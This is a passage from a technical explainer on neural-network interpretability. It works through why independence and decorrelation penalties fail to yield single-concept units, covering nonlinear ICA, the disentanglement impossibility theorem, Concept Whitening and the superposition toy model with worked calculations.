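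The argument from independence to single concepts does work if we also assume that the units are linear mixtures of concepts that are mostly non-Gaussian. This is plausible if a hidden layer represents each concept as a direction, and it is one reason to try ICA on the activations of language models. The number of concepts matters too. Wang and Seigal (2024) point out in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* that the usual condition of at most one Gaussian source applies only when there are no more sources than observed variables.

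### Nonlinear mixtures

A deep encoder can compute nonlinear functions of the concepts, and then even non-Gaussian concepts are not enough. Hyvärinen and colleagues credit the basic construction to Darmois, in 1952. Take any two variables x₁ and x₂ and define a new one,

g(x₁, x₂) = P( X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁ ),

the rank of x₂ among the values it could take given x₁. For continuous variables, this rank is spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever x₁ is, so it is independent of x₁. Together, x₁ and the rank still determine x₂.

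Suppose that two concepts, a and b, are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and that a network's first unit is a + b. Let the second unit be b's position within the range that the sum allows, scaled to run from 0 to 1. When the sum is 0.5, for example, b can lie anywhere from 0 to 0.5, so the second unit is b/0.5. In general it is b/(a + b) when the sum is at most 1, and (1 − a)/(2 − a − b) when the sum is larger. The two units are exactly independent and together determine both concepts, yet each unit depends on both a and b. The difference a − b would not be independent of the first unit, because a sum near 0 or 2 forces the difference to be near 0.

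The choice of a + b was arbitrary, since the construction would have supplied an independent partner for any other smooth mixture. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) describes the absurd result that one could call any observed variable an independent component if independence were the only criterion. Knowing the distributions of the concepts doesn't help either, because one can stretch each unit separately to match its concept's distribution. Hyvärinen and Pajunen's *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (1998, journal version 1999) showed how to construct whole families of solutions. If nothing restricts the mixing function, nonlinear ICA always has infinitely many solutions, and they differ by much more than order and scale.

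Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, turned this into a theorem about disentanglement. Let c be a vector of two or more independent concepts with a joint density. Then there are infinitely many invertible functions f such that

- f(c) has exactly the same distribution as c;
- every component of f(c) depends on every concept. (Formally, the derivative of each component with respect to each concept is nonzero almost everywhere.)

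The proof reduces the general case to rotating Gaussians:

1. Replace each concept by its rank in its own distribution, a number between 0 and 1. The ranks are independent and uniform.
2. Convert each rank into the value that has this rank in a standard Gaussian. The results are independent Gaussians.
3. Multiply them by a rotation matrix with no zero entries. They remain independent Gaussians, but each is now a mixture of all the concepts.
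4. Undo step 2 and then step 1, which restores the original distributions.

Steps 1, 2 and 4 treat each coordinate separately, so all the mixing happens in step 3. For example, suppose there are two uniform concepts, a and b, and the matrix in step 3 outputs the sum and difference of its two inputs, each divided by √2. When a and b are both 0.9, the units are 0.965 and 0.5. If a drops to 0.5 and b stays the same, the units become 0.82 and 0.18, so changing one concept has changed both units.

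Suppose a decoder turns concepts into images. A second decoder that undoes f and then applies the first produces exactly the same images from the mixed units, with the same probabilities. A training method that uses only images therefore cannot distinguish the two models. The units it learns will be mixtures of the concepts in at least one model, even with better optimisation or a perfect estimate of TC.

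The theorem assumes a density, so it doesn't cover concepts that are simply present or absent, but a network can mix those too. Suppose that half of all photographs are taken indoors, that a dog appears in 10% of them and a car in 10%, and that the three concepts are independent. Let a network have these units:

- unit 1 is active if the photograph is indoors;
- unit 2 is active if there is a dog indoors or a car outdoors;
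- unit 3 is active if there is a car indoors or a dog outdoors.

Units 2 and 3 are each active 10% of the time, independently of each other, in both indoor and outdoor photographs. All three units are therefore independent, so their total correlation is zero, and together they determine all three concepts. Yet units 2 and 3 each respond to both dogs and cars. Each is also active exactly as often as a unit for one concept would be.

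### Twelve thousand models

The theorem shows that a training method can fail to distinguish good solutions from bad ones, but not how often real networks end up with bad ones. Locatello and colleagues also ran an experiment with 12,600 models. They trained six methods, including β-VAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and both DIP-VAEs, on seven data sets, with six penalty settings per method and 50 random seeds per setting. All models used the same architecture, optimiser and number of latent variables (ten), so differences between methods came from the objective. They scored every model with six disentanglement metrics.

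The scores of the different methods overlapped heavily, and no method was consistently best. Locatello and colleagues found that the choice of method alone explained 37% of the variance in scores, on average, while method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% came from the random seed, which determines the initial weights and the order of the training examples. Because of the seed, a model trained with a bad setting often scored higher than one trained with a good setting.

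People who train without labels can't use the disentanglement metrics to pick the best of many models, because the metrics require the true values of the concepts. Locatello and colleagues therefore looked for substitutes that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error, the KL term and the estimated TC of the codes. Some of these correlated with some metrics on some data sets, but there was no clear pattern, and a lower TC was not a reliable sign of a better run. This is expected if mixtures can be as independent as separated units, although noise in the codes may also contribute, since it can hide dependence between their means.

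One could also find good settings on a data set with known concepts and reuse them elsewhere. To test this, Locatello and colleagues chose the method and penalty strength with the best score in one set of runs, then trained with these settings from a different seed. The table shows how often the resulting model did at least as well as a randomly chosen one, which would happen about half the time if the selection rule were useless. It covers the original study and their 2020 extension, which included more than 14,000 models and added real images of a robotic arm.

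| Where the settings came from | Original study | Extended study |
|---|---|---|
| Same data set, same metric | 80.7% | 81.9% |
| Same data set, different metric | 62.6% | 62.1% |
| Different data set, same metric | 59.3% | 59.6% |
| Different data set and metric | 54.9% | 52.7% |

Good settings carried over well from dSprites to a coloured version of it, but not between the other data sets. Even where they carried over, they gave no way to tell which seeds had worked. Locatello and colleagues suggest in the extended study that a method by Duan and colleagues may help to choose stable settings.

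Some of the variation in scores comes from the metrics rather than the models. The extended study compares a FactorVAE and a DIP-VAE-I, both trained on 3D Shapes, that look about equally well separated when their units are varied one at a time. The FactorVAE had a MIG of 0.66 and the DIP-VAE-I had 0.33. DCI Disentanglement, which is lower when one unit encodes several concepts, reversed the order, with 0.77 for the FactorVAE and 0.94 for the DIP-VAE-I. For someone who wants single-concept units, DCI Disentanglement is closer to the goal than MIG.

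### Biases that favour some units over others

The usual reply to the impossibility theorem is that nobody trains on arbitrary data with arbitrary networks. Locatello and colleagues accept that real data may have structure that a suitable network can exploit, so their theorem doesn't rule out success in practice. It does imply that success depends on *inductive biases*, the tendencies of a training method to prefer some solutions over others that fit equally well. The method must prefer particular solutions, and these must be the right ones for the data.

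VAEs have at least one such bias, because a standard encoder adds noise to each unit separately. Suppose an image determines concept a precisely and concept b only vaguely, so that the ideal code has Gaussian noise of variance 0.01 on a and 0.25 on b. Rotating this code by 45 degrees makes the ideal noise correlated between the two units, and the encoder cannot produce correlated noise. The closest it can get is independent noise of variance 0.019 on each unit. This raises the training loss by 0.96 nats per image, so training favours the unrotated code even though both codes have the same TC. This fits Simon and colleagues' finding that β-VAEs separated concepts less well with correlated noise.

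This bias depends on the data as well as the network. If the ideal noise has the same variance for both concepts, it stays uncorrelated after a rotation, and the rotated code has no higher loss. An image of a small shape determines its horizontal and vertical positions about equally well, which may be why one of the β-VAEs on dSprites had position units that didn't line up with the horizontal and vertical axes. Where the bias does select particular units, it selects them by how precisely an image determines them, so they need not correspond to concepts that people would recognise.

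Changes over time can also help separate concepts. If two concepts, a and b, vary independently over time, then a at one moment is also independent of b at every earlier moment, which gives the units many more conditions to satisfy. Suppose that both concepts have variance 1, but a changes slowly, with a correlation of 0.9 between consecutive video frames, while b changes quickly, with a correlation of 0.1. The units a + b and a − b have zero covariance within a frame, but the covariance of one with the previous value of the other is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Even Gaussian concepts can be separated in this way if the mixture is linear.

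Hyvärinen and colleagues review similar results for nonlinear mixtures. One theorem shows that independent time series can be recovered, up to a stretching of each one, if each depends strongly enough on its own past and is sufficiently non-Gaussian. Other theorems use an observed *auxiliary variable*, such as a class label or a known segment of a recording, that changes the distributions of the concepts. The concepts must then be independent within every class or segment, not just overall. Researchers are still looking for other sufficient assumptions, as in *Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (2025) and *Disentanglement Beyond Generative Models with Riemannian ICA* (2026).

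### Rotating a trained classifier

Image classifiers provide direct evidence that ordinary training can favour the neuron axes without any independence penalty. *Network Dissection* measured how well single units match concepts, using images whose pixels people had labelled with 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials and colours. For each unit, the method marks the places in the images where the unit's activation is in its top 0.5%. For each concept, it then divides the overlap between the marked and labelled areas by the total area they cover together. A unit counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if this ratio exceeds 0.04. A layer's score is the number of different concepts for which it has a detector.

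Bau and colleagues tested two explanations for interpretable units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places. Perhaps most directions in the layer correspond to some concept, so neurons are no more interpretable than other directions, or perhaps training aligns concepts with the neurons. They applied a random rotation to the activations of the layer's 256 units and counted the different concepts that had a detector among the rotated units. The rotation reduced this count by 80%. With partial rotations, the count fell steadily as the angle grew.

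The next layer could undo the rotation, so the network loses no information, but far fewer concepts line up with single units. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), an extended version of the work, reports that a full rotation also greatly reduced the score in two other AlexNets, one trained on a larger set of places and the other on ImageNet.

The experiment by Bau and colleagues shows that the neuron axes are special, probably because the ReLU gives the layer a privileged basis, but it doesn't show that the neurons are monosemantic. A unit could match several concepts, and they counted only the best match, so a neuron that responds to both cats and cars could be labeled a cat detector.

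Bau and colleagues also found that batch normalization made a network's units considerably less interpretable, although its accuracy was slightly higher (50.5% against 50.0%). They suspect that normalizing the activations makes it easier for the network to rotate its axes during training. They call the normalization whitening, but batch normalization doesn't decorrelate the neurons, as full whitening does. If their explanation is right, full whitening might reduce interpretability as much or more, which would count against using decorrelation to make neurons interpretable. They did not test full whitening.

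### Choosing the rotation with labels

If decorrelation leaves the rotation open, one can use other information to choose it. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, do this with labelled examples. Their layer replaces a batch normalization layer. It first whitens the activations with a matrix W and then rotates them:

z = QᵀW(x − μ).

The designer collects example images for each of k concepts and assigns each concept to an axis. Training chooses the rotation Q to maximize the average activation of each concept's examples on that concept's axis. Most of the time, training holds Q fixed and teaches the rest of the network to classify images. After every 20 batches, it updates Q with the concept examples, using a method that keeps Q an exact rotation.

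Chen, Bei and Rudin added the layer to four networks that had already learned to classify places, and trained them for one more pass through the data. The concepts, such as "person" and "airplane", came from a different data set, so the main data needed no concept labels. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. For example, it fell from 54.5% to 53.9% in an 18-layer residual network and rose from 54.7% to 54.9% in a 50-layer one.

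One measure of separation is the similarity between activations of images from different concepts, divided by the similarity between activations of images from the same concept. This ratio averaged 0.94 in the ordinary network and 0.35 with Concept Whitening. A network trained without whitening, but with an extra loss for classifying the concepts with certain units, had a ratio of 0.85, so labels alone had done little to make the concepts' activations perpendicular. Concept Whitening's axes were also generally better at ranking images of their own concept above images of 79 other concepts than the best single units of an ordinary network or the directions that other methods had found after training.

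Labelling the images that should activate an axis doesn't guarantee that the axis represents the intended concept. In an early layer, the images that most strongly activated the "airplane" axis were mostly white or grey objects on a blue background, probably because the first two layers can't represent anything as complex as an airplane. A layer also usually has many more axes than the designer has labelled concepts, and the objective doesn't assign a meaning to the remaining ones. Chen, Bei and Rudin add that complete decorrelation may be too strict for concepts that often appear together, such as airplanes and sky. They suggest whitening between broad topics and allowing correlated units within each topic.

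## When there are more sparse concepts than units

Concept Whitening can give every labelled concept its own axis only if there are at least as many axes as concepts. Elhage and colleagues suspect that large language models have fewer axes than concepts. Such a model can store facts about people with only a modest public presence, who probably come up in fewer than one in a million tokens (word-sized pieces of text). There are far too many concepts like this for each to have its own neuron, but two of them are hardly ever present at once. Elhage and colleagues built a toy model of these conditions, which is simple enough that one can calculate the independence penalties by hand.

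### The toy model of superposition

The model has n concepts and m units, with m smaller than n. Concept i has a strength xᵢ, which is 0 with probability 1 − p and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, independent of the other concepts. The units are weighted sums of the concepts,

h = Wx,

and column i of the matrix W is wᵢ, the direction of concept i. The network then reconstructs the concepts with the same weights, a bias for each concept and a ReLU:

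x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Training minimizes the average of Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where a larger importance Iᵢ makes errors on concept i more costly.

Without the ReLU, the network stores the m most important concepts along perpendicular directions and drops the rest, however sparse they are. Elhage and colleagues explain this with an approximate loss in two parts:

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)².

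The first part shrinks as the network stores more concepts. The second is *interference*, the error one concept causes in another's reconstruction when their directions overlap. In a linear network, an extra concept always increases interference by at least as much as it reduces the first part.

The ReLU changes this. For inputs that contain a single concept at full strength, the loss becomes

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ReLU(|wᵢ|² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(wᵢ · wⱼ + bⱼ)².

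The ReLU sets a negative overlap to zero, so it no longer does harm, and a negative bias can remove a small positive overlap too. Most of the remaining harm comes from inputs with several concepts, which quickly become rare as p falls. With five concepts and p = 0.01, 4.8% of inputs contain exactly one concept and only 0.1% contain more.

In the earlier example with five concepts and two units, the network stored only two concepts when all five were always present. At p = 0.2 it stored four, as two *antipodal pairs*, each made up of two concepts with opposite directions. At p = 0.1 it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

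Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the antipodal pair for concepts that are either present (1) or absent (0), each independently present with probability p. One unit holds a − b, and the outputs are ReLU(a − b) for a and ReLU(b − a) for b. Both outputs are right if at most one concept is present. If both are present, which happens with probability p², the unit is 0 and both outputs are wrong. This readout explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of each concept's variance, or 99% at p = 0.01. The best linear readout explains only half, however small p is. Accurate readout therefore requires the ReLU, and a linear probe could make a concept seem half lost when the network stores it almost perfectly.

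The pentagon also needs a bias. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and overlap by cos 72° = 0.31, so a concept that is present also slightly activates the outputs of its two neighbours. If every direction has squared length 1.45 and every bias is −0.45, the network reconstructs any single concept exactly and sets all the others to zero. It still makes errors when two concepts are present at once. For example, if they are two corners apart, both of their outputs are zero, and the output for the absent concept between them is 0.45.

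In larger networks, Elhage and colleagues also found triangles, tetrahedra and square antiprisms. With 400 equally important concepts and 30 units, antipodal pairs were the most common arrangement over a wide range of sparsity. The researchers suspect such regular shapes are partly an artifact of the toy model.

These networks were trained only on reconstruction error, but the independence penalties for such arrangements can be calculated from their definitions. The calculations below assume that concepts are independent, that each is either present or absent, and that each unit is a weighted sum of concepts. Every concept has the same probability p of being present unless stated otherwise.

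### Two concepts in one unit

Let a, b, c and d be four concepts and let the two units be

z₁ = a + 2b and z₂ = c + 2d.

The first unit depends only on a and b, and the second only on c and d, so the units are independent and their total correlation is exactly 0. Their covariance is also 0, as is the covariance between any function of one and any function of the other, so putting a projector before the penalty makes no difference.

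No information is lost either, because z₁ is 0, 1, 2 or 3 for the four combinations of a and b. The next layer can recover both concepts with two ReLU neurons, since

b = ReLU(z₁ − 1) − ReLU(z₁ − 2) and a = z₁ − 2b.

Yet both units are polysemantic. The earlier unit 10a + b also had zero total correlation, but in that case all the other units had collapsed. Here every unit is in use, so a designer who checks for collapse would find nothing wrong. The mutual information gap is also at its maximum, because each concept affects only one unit.

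This construction requires only that the first pair of concepts be independent of the second. The concepts can have any frequencies, a and b can depend on each other, and each unit can be any function of its own two concepts. A unit could also hold more than two concepts, using weights 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, until it runs out of precision. Twenty concepts would require about a million distinguishable levels.

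When concepts vary in strength, as in the toy model, antipodal pairs have an advantage. If a unit computes a + 2b and its value is 1, a could be present at full strength or b at half strength. If the unit computes a − b and only one of the concepts is present, the sign shows which one it is and the size shows its strength. The units a − b and c − d also have zero total correlation, for the same reason as before.

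### Five concepts in two units

In the pentagon, concepts also share units, but each concept can affect both of them. Let the directions have length 1 and lie at 0, 72, 144, 216 and 288 degrees. Because the concepts are independent and each has variance p(1 − p), the covariance matrix of the units is

p(1 − p) WWᵀ.

The diagonal entries of WWᵀ are the sum of the squared cosines of the five angles and the sum of their squared sines, both of which are 5/2. The off-diagonal entry is the sum of each angle's cosine times its sine, which is 0 because the angles are evenly spaced. The covariance matrix is therefore 2.5 p(1 − p) times the identity, and DeCov is 0. It would also be 0 for a hundred concepts at steps of 3.6 degrees, since the penalty doesn't depend on the number of concepts.

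*Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (2024) uses the toy model to link decorrelation in language models to monosemanticity. It replaces the toy model's measure of superposition, which is based on overlaps between concept directions, with the correlation between activations. But these quantities come from different matrices. The overlaps between concepts are the off-diagonal entries of WᵀW, which has a row for each concept. The covariances between units come from WWᵀ, which has a row for each unit. In the pentagon, the off-diagonal entries of WWᵀ are all zero, while those of WᵀW are 0.31 and −0.81.

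The argument isn't baseless, because the squared entries of the two matrices have the same sum. Shi and colleagues give the resulting bound for n directions of length 1 in m dimensions:

Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)² ≥ n(n − m)/m.

The two sides are equal exactly when WWᵀ is n/m times the identity, in which case the directions form a *tight frame*. Total overlap is therefore smallest when the units are uncorrelated and have equal variance, as in the pentagon. But this minimum is above zero whenever there are more concepts than units, and for the pentagon it is 7.5. Decorrelation can reduce interference and spread it more evenly, but it cannot end superposition without removing concepts.

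A tight frame may even help superposition to work. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, study the readout ReLU(WᵀWx + b) for concepts that are present with probability p. They prove that it identifies exactly which concepts are present, with high probability, if the directions form a nearly tight frame and no two of them overlap much. The guarantee can hold with up to about m/log n concepts present on average. A penalty that decorrelates units and equalizes their variances would bring a linear layer closer to the first of these conditions. (It does nothing for the second, as the hundred concepts at 3.6-degree steps show.)

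The pentagon's zero covariance depends on the concepts being equally frequent. If the concept at 72 degrees is present with probability 0.2 and the others with probability 0.1, the covariance of the units is 0.021 and DeCov is 0.0004. But rotating the pentagon until the more common concept lies along an axis brings the covariance back to 0. A suitable rotation makes any covariance matrix diagonal, and the toy model's next weights can undo any rotation of its units. DeCov can therefore always reach zero in a linear layer like this one without changing which concepts the network stores, how much they overlap or how well it reconstructs them.

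Real training would also change the shape. When Elhage and colleagues made one of the five concepts rarer, the other four directions moved towards its direction. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the pentagon changed into two antipodal pairs and the network stopped representing the rare concept.

Total correlation gives a different verdict on the pentagon. At p = 0.1, the first unit takes 17 values and has an entropy of 1.985 bits, while the second takes 9 values and has an entropy of 1.720 bits. The two together have 2.345 bits, so

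TC = 1.985 + 1.720 − 2.345 = 1.36 bits.

The Darmois-Skitovich theorem, which Comon relied on, explains why the total correlation cannot be zero. If two weighted sums of independent variables are independent of each other, then any variable that contributes to both sums must be Gaussian. A concept that is either present or absent is not Gaussian. Linear units therefore have zero total correlation exactly when no concept contributes to more than one of them, and four of the pentagon's concepts contribute to both units.

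With linear units, then, a total-correlation penalty does discourage one kind of mixing, in which a concept is spread over several units. It sets no limit on how many concepts share a unit. Under a strong enough penalty, a network with a pentagon would have to move each concept onto one axis or drop it. It could, for example, keep two antipodal pairs, one for each unit, and drop the fifth concept. Every unit would still be polysemantic. (Nonlinear units can spread a concept over several units even at zero total correlation, as the units for dogs and cars did.)

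### Capacity and tight frames

A layer with m units can hold more than m concepts, but only by giving some of them less than a full dimension. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the *capacity* of concept i as

Cᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²,

where the sum includes i itself. Capacity is 1 for a concept whose direction is perpendicular to all the others, and they set it to 0 for a concept that the network drops. Each concept in an antipodal pair has capacity 1/2 and each concept in the pentagon has 2/5. If the concepts are uncorrelated, Cᵢ is also the squared correlation between concept i and its readout before the bias and the ReLU. This agrees with Shi and colleagues' figure of one half for the antipodal pair.

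The capacities of all the concepts add up to at most m, so the network has to divide a limited total among them. Scherlis and colleagues show that, in the best division, a little more capacity would reduce the loss by the same amount for every concept that shares dimensions. Some concepts are so important that they get a full dimension before their benefit from extra capacity falls to that level, and others are so unimportant that they get no capacity.

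They calculate the division exactly for a toy model of their own, which uses a few squaring neurons to approximate Σᵢ vᵢxᵢ², a sum over many concepts with importances vᵢ. For concepts with mean 0 and variance 1, its expected loss is

(k − 1) Σᵢ (|wᵢ|² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)².

Here k is the kurtosis, the average of xᵢ⁴, which is 3 for a Gaussian and larger for sparse concepts. As k grows, representing each concept correctly matters more relative to avoiding overlap. If k is 3 or less, sharing dimensions never improves on giving each concept either a full dimension or none. If k is above 3, concepts share dimensions when their importances fall within a certain range, and the top of this range is (k − 1)/2 times the bottom.

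Sparsity makes this range very wide. If a concept's strength is spread evenly around zero when the concept is present, k is 1.8/p, and sharing becomes possible once p is below 0.6. At p = 0.1, concepts can share dimensions if their importances differ by at most a factor of 8.5, and at p = 0.01 the limit is almost 90.

Scherlis and colleagues also describe every arrangement that uses the whole budget. The concepts fall into blocks, concepts in different blocks don't overlap, and the directions in each block form a tight frame (possibly with different lengths). If there is only one block, uncorrelated concepts of equal variance produce uncorrelated units of equal variance. Such a layer packs in its concepts as efficiently as possible, and a covariance penalty has nothing to correct. Small blocks are easier to interpret because one can rotate the layer so that each neuron mixes only a few concepts,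 whereas in a large block each neuron mixes many.

In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) checked how close trained networks come to using the whole budget. They trained 3,200 copies of Elhage and colleagues' model, each with 1,024 concepts and between 16 and 512 units, at many levels of sparsity. The total capacity was close to m throughout, falling slightly short when the concepts were very sparse.

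They then prove that if the capacities sum to exactly m, each direction wᵢ must be an eigenvector of F = WWᵀ, and the concepts that share an eigenvalue form a tight frame. The proof shows that Cᵢ is at most wᵢᵀF⁻¹wᵢ. These upper bounds always sum to m, so the capacities can sum to m only if every Cᵢ equals its bound, which happens only if wᵢ is an eigenvector of F.

For independent concepts of equal variance, the units' covariance matrix is F times a constant, so this result shows what a covariance penalty can change in such a layer. In an example from Ivanov and colleagues, a network stores rock, paper and scissors as a triangle in two dimensions, and heads and tails as an antipodal pair in a third. F is diagonal, with entries 1.5, 1.5 and 2, and DeCov is 0 if the five concepts are treated as independent. Rotating the whole arrangement by 45 degrees, so that the pair tilts towards the triangle's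 original plane, gives two units a covariance of 0.25 p(1 − p), which makes DeCov about 0.0005 at p = 0.1. The penalty would push the network to undo the rotation, but five concepts would still share three units. Ivanov and colleagues have verified only in toy models that networks use nearly all their capacity, so a trained language model may have a less orderly covariance matrix.

### Dropping concepts or pooling them

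A network with four concepts and two units could keep its units monosemantic by storing a and c and dropping b and d. The independence penalties are zero for this solution too, so the choice between dropping concepts and pooling them depends on the reconstruction error. The table gives the total squared error over the four concepts, assuming the network outputs the average, p, for each dropped concept.

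| Units | TC and DeCov | Error at p = 0.1 | Error at p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and c | 0 | 0.18 | 0.0198 |
| a − b and c − d, read by ReLUs | 0 | 0.04 | 0.0004 |
| a + 2b and c + 2d, read exactly | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training that minimizes error plus penalty will favour pooling at either value of p. Increasing the penalty weight doesn't change this, because the penalty is zero in every row. For the antipodal pairs, pooling has the lower error whenever p is below 1/3. Shi and colleagues put the limit at 1/2 because in their comparison the network outputs 0 for the dropped concept, which is a slightly worse guess.

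Pooling can pay even if the extra concept is much less important. Let a have importance 1 and b have importance I, no larger than 1. Dropping b costs I p(1 − p), while pooling costs (1 + I)p², because both concepts are wrong when they occur together. Pooling is cheaper when

p < I / (1 + 2I).

If b is a tenth as important as a, the network should still pool them whenever p is below 0.083. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two concepts and one unit at many combinations of sparsity and importance. They found sharp boundaries between the regions where the network dropped the second concept, pooled it with the first, or gave it the whole unit. Comparing the losses of these three solutions predicted much the same boundaries.

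The advantage of pooling can grow with the size of the network. In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) replace the ReLU with an odd power, such as a cube, and assume that the concepts are equally important and can be positive or negative. They prove that m units can reduce the loss by order pm without superposition. With superposition, m units with a cube activation can reduce it by order pm³, if p is below about 1/m³ and there are more than m³ concepts. With 100 units, superposition therefore increases the reduction by a factor of order 10,000, although the theorem does not give the constants. A linear network does no better with superposition than without it.

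Preventing superposition therefore requires changing how much a network benefits from sharing neurons among concepts. Elhage and colleagues suggested doing this with a *mixture of experts*, a network divided into blocks, only a few of which are active on any input. Inactive blocks need no computation, so the network can have more neurons for the same amount of computation, which reduces the benefit of sharing them.

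Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested the idea on toy models with 100 concepts. They compared an ordinary network with 20 units to mixtures of 4, 10 and 20 experts with the same total number of parameters. The ordinary network stored the most concepts per dimension, and the number fell towards about one as the number of experts grew. The ordinary network also had consistently lower reconstruction error, but the gap narrowed with more experts. Chaudhari and colleagues call the mixtures "more monosemantic", but by this they mean only that the mixtures have less superposition, so an expert's neurons can still be polysemantic.

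### Concepts too rare for the penalty

The pentagon has no DeCov penalty because its positive and negative contributions cancel. They cannot cancel when every weight is positive, as can happen in a layer of ReLU neurons. Elhage and colleagues also trained a version of the toy model with ten concepts and a hidden layer of five ReLU neurons. When the concepts were present at least half the time, every neuron was monosemantic. As the concepts became sparser, more neurons became polysemantic. When p was 0.04 or less, the network represented each concept with a different pair of neurons, using all ten possible pairs.

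In this arrangement, any two neurons share one concept. If that concept raises both neurons by 1, it adds (p(1 − p))² to DeCov, the same amount as the two copied neurons in the earlier example. At p = 0.04, all ten concepts together add 0.015, so DeCov does respond to superposition here, but only weakly when concepts are rare. The table compares one concept's contribution to DeCov with the total correlation of two neurons that carry only that concept.

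| p | Added to DeCov | TC of the two units (bits) | Batches of 256 without the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0081 | 0.47 | almost none |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.081 | 8% |
| 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.011 | 77% |

When p falls from 0.1 to 0.001, the DeCov contribution becomes about 8,100 times smaller, while the total correlation becomes about 41 times smaller. Storing the concept instead of dropping it reduces the reconstruction error by at most p(1 − p), which becomes 90 times smaller. So as concepts get rarer, DeCov weakens relative to the reconstruction error, but total correlation does not.

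This puts a limit on what a larger DeCov weight can do. With a weight of λ, sharing the concept costs λ(p(1 − p))² and saves up to p(1 − p), so it is worthwhile if λp(1 − p) is less than 1. With λ = 100, for example, the penalty isn't strong enough to make the network drop a concept that is present in 1% of inputs or fewer. (The calculation leaves out interference, which would make sharing somewhat less attractive.)

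A penalty on correlations, as in Barlow Twins, avoids this scaling problem when two units are exact copies. It also works if each unit carries k equally rare concepts and the two units share one of them, since their correlation is then 1/k. It works less well when a rare concept shares its units with common ones. Suppose two units share a concept with p = 0.001, and each also carries its own concept with p = 0.1. Their correlation is only 0.011, and its square is 0.0001.

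Such scaling doesn't help when the batch contains no example of the concept. At p = 0.001, 77% of batches of 256 inputs have none, and in those batches the shared concept has no effect on the activations, the penalty or its gradient. Estimates of total correlation from these batches have the same problem. For a 95% chance of at least one example, a batch needs about 3,000 inputs at p = 0.001, and about 3 million if the concept is present once in a million inputs.

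Chance covariances between other units can also hide the effect of the shared rare concept. Two independent units, each representing one concept with p = 0.1, have zero covariance over the whole data set, but in batches of 256 their squared covariance averages 0.00003. That is about thirty times what the shared rare concept adds over the whole data set.

These difficulties may be greatest in the layers where people use the penalty most. Cogswell and colleagues typically apply DeCov to fully connected layers near the end of a network. Elhage and colleagues note that the proportion of polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1 increases with depth. They suggest that later layers represent more complex things, such as a floppy ear rather than an edge, and that these appear in fewer images.

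## Concepts that occur together

The calculations for the toy model assumed that concepts occur independently, which is also the first premise of the argument from independence to single concepts. But real concepts often occur together. For example, cows usually stand on grass, bananas are usually yellow, and every dog is an animal. An independence penalty therefore raises the loss when each of these concepts has its own unit.

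### Animals and dogs

Suppose that 10% of inputs contain an animal and 2% contain a dog. Because every dog is an animal, there are three kinds of input: 90% have no animal, 8% have an animal other than a dog, and 2% have a dog. Let one unit be 1 when there is an animal and another be 1 when there is a dog. Their covariance is

P(animal and dog) − P(animal) P(dog) = 0.02 − 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.018.

The standard deviations are 0.3 and 0.14, so the correlation is 0.43. The total correlation (TC) of two units is the information that one gives about the other. Knowing whether there is an animal reduces the dog unit's entropy from 0.141 bits to 0.072 bits, so TC is 0.069 bits.

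Now let the animal unit ignore dogs, so that it responds only to other animals. The network loses no information, because the next layer can recover "animal" by adding the two units. But the units are now almost independent. Apart from swapping units or exchanging on and off, two on-off units can distinguish the three kinds of input in only three ways:

| Units | Correlation | TC (bits) | DeCov |
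|---|---|---|---|
| animal; dog | 0.43 | 0.069 | 0.00032 |
| animal other than a dog; dog | −0.04 | 0.002 | 0.000003 |
| animal; animal other than a dog | 0.88 | 0.330 | 0.0052 |

Both penalties favour the second row. The differences are small, but all three codes allow perfect reconstruction, so even a weak penalty can decide between them. The result is bad for interpretability, since anyone who takes the first unit for an animal detector will conclude that a photograph of a dog contains no animal. If cats and horses had their own units too, removing them from the animal unit would lower the penalty further, until that unit represented only animals without a unit of their own. (Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as sparse sums over a larger set of units, can make a similar substitution, called *feature absorption*.)

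The mutual information gap (MIG) has the same flaw. For the concepts "animal" and "dog", it is 0.68 for the exact pair of units and 0.77 for the pair in the second row, because it penalizes any information that two units share about a concept.

Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, argue that some sharing is unavoidable. A unit that perfectly represents the shape of a banana also makes yellow likely. They therefore ask only that a unit carry no further information about other concepts once its own concept is known:

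I(zⱼ; other concepts | own concept) = 0.

The plain animal unit satisfies this condition because it is always 1 when there is an animal. The unit that ignores dogs does not, because among animals its value distinguishes dogs from the rest. This information averages 0.072 bits over all inputs.

In tests on artificial codes, Almudévar and Ortega found that when the concepts were strongly dependent, even perfect codes never reached the maximum on MIG, SAP or the FactorVAE metric, though they did on the researchers' own scores. But those scores need labels for the concepts, and because they sort values into bins, they have no gradient to use in training.

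### When mixing improves the fit

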